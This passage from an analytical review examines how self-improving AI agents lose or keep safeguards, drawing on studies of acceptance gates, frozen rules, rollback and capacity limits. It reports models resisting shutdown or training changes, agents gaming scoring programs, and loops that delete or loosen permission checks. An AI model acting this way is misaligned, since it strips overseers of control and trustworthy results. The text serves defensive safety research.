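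Another condition weakens the argument more. The penalty on changes to preferences doesn't hold if the agent is "desperate", meaning that it expects to fall short of its preferences. Buteau argues that an aligned agent would be desperate only in a crisis that people shared, when they would want it to take risks. But an agent with an ambitious goal may always expect to fall short of it. For example, a coding agent that prefers an empty bug queue but expects a full one every night would be desperate each time. The brake would then be weakest in the agents with the most reason to change themselves.

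Buteau's tests used very small agents, with between 28 and 1,738 parameters. The penalty on a change to perception grew roughly with the square of the change's size, as predicted, and desperation weakened the brake by a factor of 100 to 400. The tests measured the penalty but not whether an agent would turn down a change because of it. Because the penalty depends on the size of a change and not on which safeguard it removes, it might do little to stop an agent from deleting a single line that enforces a spending cap.

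*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) would make a design of this kind easier to inspect by writing the agent's beliefs and preferences separately in ordinary language. It proposes safety experiments but reports no results. Buteau says today's deep learning lacks the properties his theorems need.

### From ideal agents to language models

A trained language model has no explicit utility function. Training rewards some outputs over others and leaves the model with habits that may or may not amount to pursuing a goal. So neither the worrying theorems nor the reassuring ones are proofs about language models. Everitt and colleagues defend studying perfectly rational agents on the grounds that increasingly intelligent systems may approach perfect rationality, but nobody knows how close a model has to come before the results apply.

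Some of the results clearly don't fit a bounded self-improving agent yet. The realistic agent keeps its goals because it knows what each change to itself will do, but Lin and colleagues' agent could not foresee what its edits would break. In that respect, their agent is closer to the ignorant agent, which can damage a safeguard without any reason to. The results on interruption may not apply either, because Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are easy to make safely interruptible. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models.

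In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism or tried to avoid changes to their training, often when this helped them finish a task or keep a goal. Others complied, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. It is hard to tell whether a model that resists is reasoning from a goal, repeating a habit of getting past obstacles or imitating stories about AI. The results fit Omohundro's claim that such tendencies appear unless something counteracts them, but don't show that every capable model will resist.

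His argument applies more firmly to the whole self-improvement loop than to the model inside it. The company's loop keeps a new harness if it fixes more bugs, and this rule works like a utility function whatever the model is trying to do. If a harness without a permission check fixes more bugs, the loop will tend to keep it, even if the model removed the check by accident. Keeping old versions for rollback barely affects the score, so the loop has little tendency to remove them. A spending cap or a wait for human approval may lower the score every night, which would favour harnesses without it. The company can subtract points for violations, but only for those its tests detect, whereas a limit outside the agent's write perimeter doesn't depend on the score.

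## What happens when self-improving agents can edit their own safeguards?

A safeguard that the agent can edit lasts only if the score or the gate protects it. Many safeguards are editable because they are sentences in the prompts and notes that the agent revises to do its job better. Others are code, like the logging that the Darwin Gödel Machine removed. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 examined how agents lose safeguards and how they can recover them.

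### Loops that reward only performance

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured agents' safety before and after applying existing self-improvement methods, which were designed to raise performance. One coding agent wrote down strategies from past tasks and read them before starting new ones. Without these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of fixing bugs on SWE-bench, with the model's weights unchanged, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

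Another system, AFlow, searches for the best way to arrange calls to a model. After 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems, it produced a workflow that calls the model three times and selects the best answer. With this workflow, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favored more detailed answers, which may be more harmful when the request is harmful.

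Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models that trained on tasks they had invented became steadily less safe, even though the tasks were not openly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60, it had learned that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence about self-improvement. Eight models created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of 25 test cases, but the test had no baseline from before the agents began making tools, so it may show only that the models wrote careless code.

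Simple remedies improved safety but did not fully restore it. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

It is not very surprising that safety declines in a loop that rewards only performance. A designer could argue that a better acceptance gate would fix this.

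### Four rules against one harm

So and colleagues tested that reply with ten kinds of gate. Their assistant has several people's login details and works in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps and users. In a trap task, the assistant's note for Amazon, Gmail or Venmo contains another person's working login, which the task never requires. A program records harm if the assistant does anything in that person's account after logging in.

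Four written rules guard against this:

- an owner label, which puts a name on every note
- a matching rule, which allows a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own
- an account check, which the assistant makes after logging in
- a general warning to use only the requester's logins

The other environment, OpsSim, simulates a service where the agent clears out stale entries. In its trap tasks, the notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete something still in use. It also has four rules, and the most important is to ask the owner before deleting anything.

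So and colleagues measured harm under all 16 combinations of the four rules. With no rules, the AppWorld assistant, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, misused a login in 69% of trap tasks. With only one rule in place, the rate fell to zero for the owner label, under 1% for the matching rule, 17% for the warning and 42% for the account check.

A harness counts as protected if it causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. With all four rules in place, the margin is two, because deleting any one rule leaves the harness protected, but deleting both the owner label and the matching rule raises harm to 5.8%. The measure is coarse. With a 10% threshold, the same harness would have a margin of three.

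So et al. call a deletion "masked" if the remaining rules still protect the harness. A gate compares the new version with the old one, and after a masked deletion there is almost no new harm to detect. Masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the harness unprotected. A typical batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, so a gate that checked all four would detect new harm from a masked deletion only about 6% of the time (1 − 0.984⁴).

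The gate is right that the new version is safe, but the next deletion may start from a smaller margin.

### Losing rules by chance

In 393 of the 411 loops, So and colleagues planted the deletions themselves. In each of up to eight generations, they proposed deleting one of the remaining rules at random, and the gate accepted or rejected the proposal. Programmers evaluate test suites in a similar way, by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether any tests fail.

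In AppWorld, the rules hardly affected how many ordinary tasks the assistant solved. A gate that accepted any gain in the number of solved tasks let through 48% of the deletions, largely because results vary from run to run. For the same reason, it would have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing. This gate left five of six harnesses unprotected, four of them with no rules at all. The apparent gains disappeared on fresh tasks, where the final harnesses solved 36% and the original solved 40%.

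Another gate compared the two versions on the tasks that only one of them solved, and required the new version's lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It accepted 4% of deletions and left none of the six harnesses unprotected.

Such a gate slows chance losses but doesn't end them, because a loss can still happen by luck in any generation. So et al. projected a 19% chance that a harness would be unprotected by generation 64. The gate also rejects most modest improvements, and much of its safety therefore comes from allowing very little change.

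### Losing rules for real gains

A significance test offers no protection when deleting a rule really does help the agent finish its tasks. In OpsSim, So and colleagues created this situation by allowing only three steps per task. An agent that asks the owner and does a trial run first may run out of steps. The agent completed 30% of the harmless tasks with all four rules and 100% with none.

For three of the models, the rule to ask the owner was the only one that was sufficient on its own. The significance gate still accepted its deletion in 15 of 20 proposals that started from the full set of rules. In 12 loops with DeepSeek, this gate left seven harnesses unprotected, compared with 11 for the gate that accepted any gain.

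The size of the batch matters here, and in an unexpected direction. Let g be the average gain in task success from deleting a rule, n the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task. The chance that the significance gate accepts the deletion is roughly

Φ(g√n/σ − 1.64)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the gain is real, a larger batch makes acceptance more likely.

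Suppose a rule causes the agent to fail 15% of tasks, and deleting it causes no new failures. In a batch of 20, deleting the rule lets the agent complete about three more tasks. Three changed results would all be improvements by chance one time in eight, so the test rejects the deletion. In a batch of 40, the agent completes about six more tasks. Six changed results would all be improvements by chance only one time in 64, so the test accepts the deletion.

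So and colleagues found this pattern when they allowed four steps, so that following the rules did not lower task success, and then had the owner stay silent on some tasks. Batches of 20 kept all six harnesses protected but lowered task success by 15 percentage points. With batches of 40, all six harnesses lost their protection. The true gap in protection between the two batch sizes is probably smaller, because a simulation fixed before the runs predicted about two losses with batches of 20.

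With batches of 120, the gate lost five of six harnesses but only three points. This figure is less reliable because the batches reused tasks from a pool of 60. If each task had counted once, four of the ten acceptances across the two sets of 120-task loops would have been rejections.

More data helps a gate detect what it measures, so a gate that measures task success gets better at finding safeguards that reduce task success. Data about harm can instead help keep safeguards in place. When So and colleagues made half of each batch trap tasks, a gate that rejected any new harm kept all six OpsSim harnesses protected even with three steps, but it still accepted all 17 masked deletions.

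### Safe under one model

The AppWorld results show how much remained after each gate. The second-to-last column gives misuse in trap tasks after So and colleagues swapped in Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. The last column gives success on ordinary tasks under DeepSeek.

| What the gate required | Harnesses left unprotected | Average margin | Misuse under the weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
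| Any gain | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Any gain, and no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Any gain, and a pass on 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Any gain, and protection after removing any one rule | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| A significant gain | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The gate with 120 trap runs never let a harness become unprotected, but five of its six final harnesses had a margin of only one. This small margin makes no difference as long as the model stays the same.

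The harness whose misuse rate jumped to 57.5% under Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, had kept only the matching rule. DeepSeek can rely on either that rule or the owner label, but Qwen3-30B depends mainly on the label. Under Qwen3-30B, harnesses with the label and at least one other rule misused a login in 2 of 200 runs (1%). Harnesses with only the label did so in 9 of 40 runs (22.5%), and harnesses without the label did so in 89 of 200 (44.5%). So two rules that look interchangeable under one model may not be interchangeable under another.

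However, Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, and few companies would use a model for work it nearly always fails at. Among harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, those from the significance gate had an advantage of about 30 percentage points under Qwen3-30B, but only 2.5 points under two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The result is therefore a bigger worry for a company that moves its agent to a cheaper model than for one that upgrades.

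### Edits that delete nothing

In the other 18 loops, So and colleagues let DeepSeek rewrite the harness freely. Seven of the ten accepted edits to the safety text loosened a check. The ten edits raised success on fresh tasks by an average of 7.5 percentage points, so the results were not just luck.

One proposed edit told the assistant to check the account after login only if it was unsure whose login it had used. This skips the check when the assistant is confident and wrong, which is the case the check exists for. When the edited rule was the only one in the harness, the assistant misused logins in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% under the original wording.

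A harness can also become less safe even if the wording of its rules doesn't change. When So and colleagues three times ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, without modifying it, all three final harnesses kept the credential rules and caused no harm under DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had turned the template for the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored details. Under Qwen3-30B, one of these harnesses misused logins in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, compared with none in 80 for the original. The numbers are small, but a model used to check for weakened rules had marked every rule in both harnesses as intact.

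Two harmless edits can be dangerous together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lets a group of people use any bank account in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Either update is safe alone, but with both, Bob can use the account.

*HarnessX* reports a similar problem with task performance. Its gate rejected any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. Five edits of the same type passed in a row, and then a sixth caused a 14% drop. None of the six violated the gate's rule, because each edit's effect on the others was too small for the gate to detect.

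### Freezing the text or testing each removal

So and colleagues tried two remedies that protect the margin directly. The simpler one makes the safety text read-only. In four loops where DeepSeek could rewrite everything else, the final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than any other group of free-rewriting loops. They caused no harm when run with DeepSeek and misused logins in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B.

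In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses protected. It reduced task success by only about five percentage points compared with the gate that accepted any gain, because the loop could still delete the surrounding rules that lowered task success.

Someone has to know which text to freeze, though, and the agent can still undermine it by adding other text. One of the four AppWorld harnesses gained a tip discouraging "extra profile/account checks", which undercuts the frozen rule requiring an account check.

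The other remedy tests what would happen if one more rule failed. Before accepting a change to the safety text, the gate removes each remaining rule in turn and runs 30 trap tasks. It accepts the change only if the harness stays protected every time. In AppWorld, this left no harness unprotected and did not reduce task success, but it took about 1,200 extra runs over six loops.

In OpsSim with three steps, the same gate also kept every harness protected, but task success was 65% instead of 100%. It preserved three rules where one would have been enough for the current model. A company might reasonably decline to give up 35 percentage points of task success for that redundancy, especially if it can freeze the one rule that matters. The gate can also miss changes in wording that weaken a rule. In all three loops where DeepSeek could rewrite the text freely, the gate allowed it to weaken the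 matching rule.

### How much weight the results can bear

Both environments are simulations with one type of harm each, and most of the deletions were planted. Before running the tests, So and colleagues registered 177 predictions. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part, and six could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind their main claims met the registered prediction. None of the seven misses reversed a claim, and two were misses only because the effect was stronger than predicted.

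Publishing this tally makes the paper more credible but shows that the theory is unfinished. So and colleagues developed their account of chance losses only after a predicted real gain from deletions in AppWorld failed to replicate. The effect of batch size is better supported, because it follows from how significance tests work.

A bigger limitation is that strong models may not need the written rules at all. Losing a written safeguard matters only for harms that the model wouldn't avoid without it. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted the instruction to ask customers for confirmation before changing their records, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes.

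### How failures persist after tests find them

A loop may eventually let a real failure through, and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens next. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's first author is also called Zhang, but the teams are different.) The agents' editable parts are small programs that perform protected actions, such as writing a file or acting with a user's consent. A language model repeatedly rewrites each program, usually to make it use fewer resources, under instructions to obey every permission rule. A separate record of what each program did reveals any unauthorised action and prevents a program from passing by refusing all requests.

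A program can save money by checking a permission once, remembering the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes. This is safe until the researchers introduce delegated permissions, which someone higher up can withdraw without changing the token. The program then keeps acting on a permission that no longer exists. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were unsafe after a change of this kind, despite full testing beforehand. The original programs, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

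Zhang and colleagues then ran 48 histories with parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both archive earlier versions with their scores. After the permissions changed, the old scores still favoured the unsafe programs. In 22 histories, the system was still selecting the same unsafe program after 100 rounds, even though each of their archives contained a correct alternative.

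In one history, the unsafe program came from round 3, and the archive already held correct versions from rounds 9 and 13. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the round 13 version without writing new code. Across all 48 histories, updating the scores removed every unsafe selection on the original tests. On new combinations of events, it reduced unsafe selections from 25 to three.

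It also matters which program the system rechecks. In a separate set of 72 histories, rechecking only the program that the model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs in use, while rechecking the program that would run left none on the original tests.

A failure can persist even when the scores are current. Many loops keep the existing version if every new proposal fails, which is a mistake if the existing version has failed too. In 14 comparisons where the existing version and every proposal failed, this rule left an unsafe program running every time, while restoring the original program made all 14 safe. That result is almost guaranteed when the original is correct, but a designer who thinks of rejection as the safe choice could easily miss the problem.

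### Repairing a failed program

The same rule affects repair, because the model usually edits the version that the loop kept. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs and gave the model six rounds to fix each one. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the model edited the failed version, compared with one when it edited the original. Weaker models accounted for most of this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

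Even a good editor can leave unsafe programs in use before it reaches the final version. In another test, 66 histories began and ended with correct programs, but in 39 of them Sonnet produced an unsafe version that the loop selected. A company that checked only the final programs would have missed all of these failures.

Self-improvement still cut running costs when a safeguard kept the programs correct. The ordinary rules used partial tests for the first three rounds and kept the existing version whenever every proposal failed. In 288 histories of 12 rounds each, programs under these rules cut costs by 61%, but only 193 were fully correct at the end. With rollback to a version that passes the current tests, all 288 were correct and costs fell by 43.5%. Rollback gave up less real benefit than this difference suggests, because some of the cheaper programs saved money by skipping checks they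 needed.

These savings leave out the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing would cost more than the improvements saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost with rollback would be about 35% below the original program's.

These remedies depend on knowing exactly what is allowed. Zhang and colleagues had correct starting programs, written permission rules and tests they could trust. Self-improvement doesn't always make an agent less safe, however. When they also tested agents that handle ordinary airline and retail conversations, they found no clear increase in unauthorised actions over six generations. Under the condition that pushed hardest for efficiency, unauthorised proposals fell from 16 to 14 out of 168.

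### Conditions nobody has tried

Across the studies, a good score or a passed test was little evidence of how a harness or program would behave under conditions it did not cover. Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules, So and colleagues changed the model, and Shao and colleagues checked for harms that the loops had never scored. In each case, a harness or program that had looked fine either became less safe or turned out to be less safe already.

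None of the studies tested a proposer that was trying to defeat the gate. The planted deletions were random, the models that rewrote text did so to save steps or money, and Zhang and colleagues told theirs to preserve the permission rules. A proposer that learned which edits pass could do more damage, for example by deleting only rules whose loss is masked. None of the studies let the agent edit the gate itself or measured how often agents in real use lose safeguards.

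None of them tested whether human approval would stop these losses, either. *HarnessX* lets a person approve risky edits, but its experiments did not use this feature. An engineer would probably reject an edit that deleted the owner label. The edit that limited the account check to doubtful cases is harder to catch, because it looks like a sensible way to save a step.

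## Which brakes matter most?

The six brakes on the software company's coding agent fail in different ways, and four questions help compare them. Does the brake still work when the agent's edits push against it? Would anyone notice if it failed? Could the company undo the damage? How much improvement does the company lose by keeping it? A brake matters most if the other brakes depend on it, if its failure is hard to see, or if the harm it prevents is permanent. The lost improvement matters because people will be most tempted to loosen the brakes that limit improvement the most.

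### Rules that the agent can rewrite

If a program can rewrite all of its own code, no rule inside it is unconditionally secure. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves this for a program with two parts. One part, the body, carries out all the program's operations. The other is a stored description of the body, which lets the program reconstruct its own complete text. The body contains the code that tests and edits the program, settings that select the test and the editing procedure, and spare space. The proof shows that this program can be turned into any other program, such as a copy that lacks its rule about passwords.

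1. The program uses an editing procedure that writes every possible text into the spare space in turn, shortest first, and a test that accepts every edit. After a finite number of edits, the spare space contains the text of the target program.
2. One more edit makes that text the whole program.

The program can also replace its own editing code without ever breaking. It stores the new code in the spare space, changes a setting so that the next version starts from there, and then overwrites the old code.

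The proof needs strong assumptions. The program must be able to read and change all of itself, and the proof uses an editing procedure and a test chosen to make the change possible. A program with the same two parts would never lose a rule if its editing procedure always returned the same text. The theorem therefore shows that the program's layout doesn't protect the rule. A strict internal test might still protect it, but only as long as that test never approves a bad edit, including an edit to itself. The route in the proof is also extremely long, since going through every text of just 20 characters from a 100-character alphabet would take 10^40 edits.

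Zhang, Yuan and Zhang do not claim that today's language models meet their conditions. An agent that rewrites its harness but not its model's weights changes only part of itself, so their proof does not cover habits trained into the weights.

A rule in the harness is therefore only as safe as the worst edit the agent ever adopts, while a rule in a read-only file depends on one setting that an engineer can check. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang go further and call human and institutional oversight the only outside boundary available at present. That seems wrong, because their own result also allows a boundary in hardware or in the software that runs the program. A folder that the operating system makes read-only is an ordinary example.

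*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent with a boundary like this. Its kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive of earlier versions, the budget and the acceptance gate. Its genome holds the prompts, tools, skills and instructions that the agent may rewrite. Before running any tests, the kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the kernel's files. The agents work in containers that don't include the kernel's files, so they can't read their hidden grade or change how the kernel computes it.

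Comparing files byte by byte makes direct tampering easy to notice. A gap in the perimeter is harder to notice, because an edit made through it looks like any other permitted edit. If the agent can also write to the logs, it may erase the evidence of the failure.

The perimeter can also block useful changes. In the Infinity Machine, each attempt at a problem began with a strategy from a fixed list, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". The list was part of the kernel, so the system could not replace it. When the starting solution already equalled the published record, agents with the "conservative" strategy returned it unchanged. The operator replaced the list for mathematics problems by hand. In the next session, an agent with one of the new strategies lowered the best known bound in a quantum computing problem from 12 to 10, although the operator's notes had also suggested the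 direction.

Ganesan wants future versions to propose their own strategies through the gate. This looks like a safe way to widen the perimeter, because a strategy affects how an agent searches but not how the kernel grades what it finds. The company could similarly let its agent edit a great deal, as long as the agent cannot change anything used to judge whether an edit is good or permitted.

### A protected evaluator can still be wrong

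Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach does not fix the evaluator's existing mistakes. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation part of its definition of a self-evolving harness. The agent may revise the checks it runs on its own work, but never the final assessment or the records behind it. The Infinity Machine has this separation, and its agents still found ways to earn scores they did not deserve.

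Ganesan ran the system on fourteen problems in six days, for about $180 in model usage, and it improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information. Agents also gamed the scoring four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. The true best was five adjustable parameters. After two and a half minutes, an agent claimed to have reached one. It had written the other four numbers into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count.

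Another task was to find planets by the dips in brightness they cause when they pass in front of their stars. Agents submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. After the operator tightened the rules, an agent found no cap on the credit for events that occurred only once or twice and submitted 279 of them.

These agents found solutions that the scoring program scored too highly, but none of them changed the program itself. According to Ganesan, two of the verifiers, both written by the operator, remained exploitable for a full round before the operator fixed them.

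An evaluator that fails in this way produces a higher score, just as real success would, so its failure is easy to miss. Ganesan credits two defences, hidden test data and testing each verifier on known right and wrong answers. Reading the agents' notes and final messages is also worth doing and takes less effort. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole there before the operator saw it in the scores. This works only while agents write down what they are doing.

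The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses the problem and writes the verifier. Normally a person has to approve any verifier an agent writes, but in this mode three checks replace that approval.

1. The kernel runs the verifier on cases with known answers.
2. A second agent tries to construct false solutions that the verifier accepts, and the kernel replays each of them.
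3. After the search, an agent that has never seen the verifier writes its own checker and applies it to the best solution.

The second agent also checks that the record to beat is current. In the first of three autonomous runs, it found that the supposed record of 215 was out of date because a published solution had already reached 223. Without this check, the system would have reported a discovery that other people had already made.

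In another run, all three checks missed a fault that reversed the score. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The third check examines only the highest-scoring solution, so a new record would have stayed in the archive unreported.

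The checks missed the fault because they tested whether the verifier accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better solutions scored higher. More checks of the same kind would not have helped. The operator had made the same mistake on a chip design task, but noticed it and cancelled the run before any agent started. Several machine checks can therefore miss the same fault, even if different agents carry them out, though one case on each side is too little evidence to show that people are better at catching it.

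These incidents provide little evidence about self-modification, because the system barely modified itself. Only one change it wrote for itself reached the gate, a set of four pieces of advice drawn from agents' notes. The advice raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944, but the gate rejected it because it made the agent 2.02 times as expensive to run, above the limit of 1.5 times. All the discoveries therefore came from the original version. The study had one operator and no repeated runs, and Ganesan did not search the records systematically for attempts to escape or to read hidden data. The results are good evidence that strong agents quickly find holes in an evaluator, but they don't show how often a self-improving agent would attack its own gate.

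A good gate is also expensive. Wei and colleagues give a rule for admitting changes on the basis of fresh tests. If the agent tries at most K candidates in each of T rounds, and the company accepts a probability δ of ever admitting a change that makes the agent worse on average, then a candidate must beat the current version on m new tasks by more than

√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m)

Suppose the company tests 260 candidates a year, one at a time, and sets δ at 1%. If each test uses 200 new bugs, a candidate's fix rate has to be 32 percentage points higher than the current version's. With 2,000 new bugs per test, the required margin falls to ten points, but the company needs 520,000 new bugs a year. A more refined statistical test would need fewer bugs.

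The rule doesn't allow reusing old bugs, even though that would save resources. Wei and colleagues point out that even secret tests lose their independence once their results influence later proposals. A company that wants to reuse its tests needs a different kind of guarantee, and a capacity limit is one way to get it.

### What a capacity limit guarantees

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proves that learning guarantees survive self-modification if and only if the agent's reachable capacity is bounded. The theorem applies to the union of all the model families that the agent's self-modification procedure could lead to.

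Limiting each family separately is not enough. A fixed lookup table gives only one answer to each question, so its VC dimension is zero. But an agent that can replace its table with any other table can reach every possible set of answers, so the VC dimension of the combined family is infinite.

The paper's main example is a program that sorts numbers into "yes" and "no" by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can fit any set of answers for d + 1 different numbers. Suppose the program has 20 past cases and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit. By degree 19, it can fit all 20 cases perfectly, even if the answers are random. Every step looked like progress, but the perfect fit is no evidence about case 21. Switching to a faster fitting method would have been harmless, because the program would still be choosing from the same family of polynomials.

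The paper proposes a guardrail with two gates. A change passes the capacity gate if the new family of models lies inside a reference family that people fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is below a cap. It passes the validation gate if the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most that any measured error in the reference family is likely to be off by, and τ is the real improvement the designers want from each change.

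Suppose ε is two percentage points, τ is one point, and the current version has a measured error of 20%. A new version must have a measured error of 15% or less. The true error of the current version is at least 18%, and the true error of the new version is at most 17%, so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least one point. Since the true error starts at no more than 22% and can't fall below zero, the agent can make at most 22 accepted changes.

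The company can reuse the same tests for all of these changes because ε already covers every model in the reference family, but it needs a large test set from the start. Leaving out a constant factor, it needs (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² tests, where K is now the capacity cap. For ε of two points and δ of 1%, that is about 36,500 tests with a cap of 10 and 261,500 with a cap of 100.

If the company limits a coding agent's harness to 100,000 bytes, there are about 2^800,000 possible harnesses. If the model's weights are also fixed and each harness gives one definite answer in each case, the VC dimension is at most about 800,000. The theorem's condition therefore holds, as it would for a limit of any size, but the two-gate rule would need about two billion tests, which is too many to be practical. The company needs a much tighter measure of capacity. The paper calls it an open problem to build measures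 that people can compute and that remain valid when several kinds of change combine.

A more basic objection is that an agent can lose a guarantee covering every possible distribution of data without failing on the data the company actually has. Large neural networks have enormous capacity and often generalise well. The paper accepts this, but argues that a fixed model differs from an agent that keeps accepting changes on limited evidence and may eventually leave every range in which such a guarantee holds. This is right about the guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect a particular agent to fail, and no indication of when it would.

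The guarantee has other limits that matter more to the company. It assumes that all the data come from one unchanging distribution, but a product's bugs change as the product does. It also covers only errors on the measured task, so an agent can stay within the cap and still misuse a password. And it holds only if the agent cannot weaken the two gates, as the paper points out, so the capacity limit depends on the write perimeter.

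### Frozen weights and growing tools

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* bases its warning about frozen weights on a simple limit. If an agent's quality score can't exceed 1 and starts at 0.4, its future gains add up to at most 0.6, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent avoids this slowdown only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing.

The paper hypothesizes that new tools can make this set grow while the weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation. It could then check patches it couldn't check before, and adopt some of them. The paper also assumes that the weights ultimately limit what any collection of tools can achieve. If both assumptions are right, frozen weights guarantee that the agent will eventually level off, but not that it will improve slowly or steadily until then.

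Both assumptions remain untested. The paper proposes but does not run an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add one tool at a time and measure the gains in each round. Its data show that the amount of code changed falls over the course of 401 real development sessions, but programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed, so the data do not identify the cause. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with fixed weights show that changes to the harness can improve an agent a lot, but not that the improvement would continue. The cautious choice is to count tools as part of the agent's capacity and to test the agent again whenever it gains a new kind of tool or somebody retrains the model.

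Losing capacity control would also be hard to notice. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper by the same three researchers who proved the capacity theorem, describes a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and changes itself so that each new correction has less effect. Meanwhile, its task scores keep rising and it still behaves well in familiar tests. The paper suggests occasionally giving such a system a small batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes in related cases. That is a sensible test for the company's agent too. If an engineer corrects how it handles passwords in email and it keeps making the same mistake in payment records, the correction has not generalised.

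### Spending and rate caps

A spending cap works without the agent's cooperation and without any understanding of what the agent is doing. In the Infinity Machine, one agent spent $7.15 and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. Ganesan then added a spending limit for each run. The kernel checks it before every call to the model, so a run can exceed the limit by at most the cost of one call. A failure of the cap would show up in the next bill.

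But a spending cap is a poor limit on harm, since sending a password to an outside server costs almost nothing. The rate cap does more for safety because it gives the other brakes time to work. Suppose the company takes four weeks to discover that a change was bad. At five changes a week, as many as 20 later changes could depend on it. At 100 a week, there could be 400, and an engineer would have to work out which of them are still sound.

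Both caps can also block useful changes. The Infinity Machine's cost limit blocked the only improvement the system had found for itself, although Ganesan notes that the gain was small enough to be noise. People can reasonably relax a limit like this on economic grounds, as long as reviewers still have the time they need.

### Where rollback stops

Rollback is the easiest brake to keep, because storing old versions takes little space and blocks no improvements. But it cannot undo damage outside the software, and on a robot even the restored version may no longer work as it did before.

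*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that practice changes the conditions a robot works in, as objects move, grippers wear and sensors drift out of calibration. Suppose a robot arm adopts an update that makes it grip too hard, and the company discovers this after 300 attempts. Restoring last month's controller may not bring back last month's performance, because that controller was suited to fresh gripper pads and has never run on the worn ones.

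The failure may also take longer to discover on a robot. A program can usually check code by running tests, but a robot has to judge from its sensors whether a grasp succeeded. An automatic check can miss a failure that the sensors don't register, and the robot then learns from the wrong result and repeats the action, adding wear with each attempt.

With a coding agent, harm can also spread within the company's own systems. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. Only one saves it as a reusable skill. That agent gets a high score and uses the skill in later work, and somebody then trains a new model on records of that work. The new model may pick up the same habit, and deleting the skill will not remove it from the model.

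To undo a change like this, the company needs to know which later versions, skills and training data came from it. Gong and colleagues call this provenance. None of the company's six brakes provides it, although a log that the agent cannot edit would be a good start. Without provenance, the company could restore the agent to Monday's version while still running three other programs that learned from Tuesday's version.

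### Approval when there are too many changes to read

Human approval is the only one of the six brakes that can catch a harm nobody thought of in advance, but it is also the slowest. An engineer who can read 25 changes a week has to decide what to do when the agent produces 500.

If the engineer reads only a random sample of the changes, the company should treat her review as an inspection of the automatic gate, not as approval. Suppose ten of the 500 changes each week are harmful and she recognises any harmful change she reads. On average, she will stop 0.5 harmful changes a week and the other 9.5 will take effect, so her review is nearly worthless as a barrier. But she has a 40% chance of seeing at least one harmful change in any week and an 87% chance over four weeks, so she will probably find out within a month that the gate is letting harm through.

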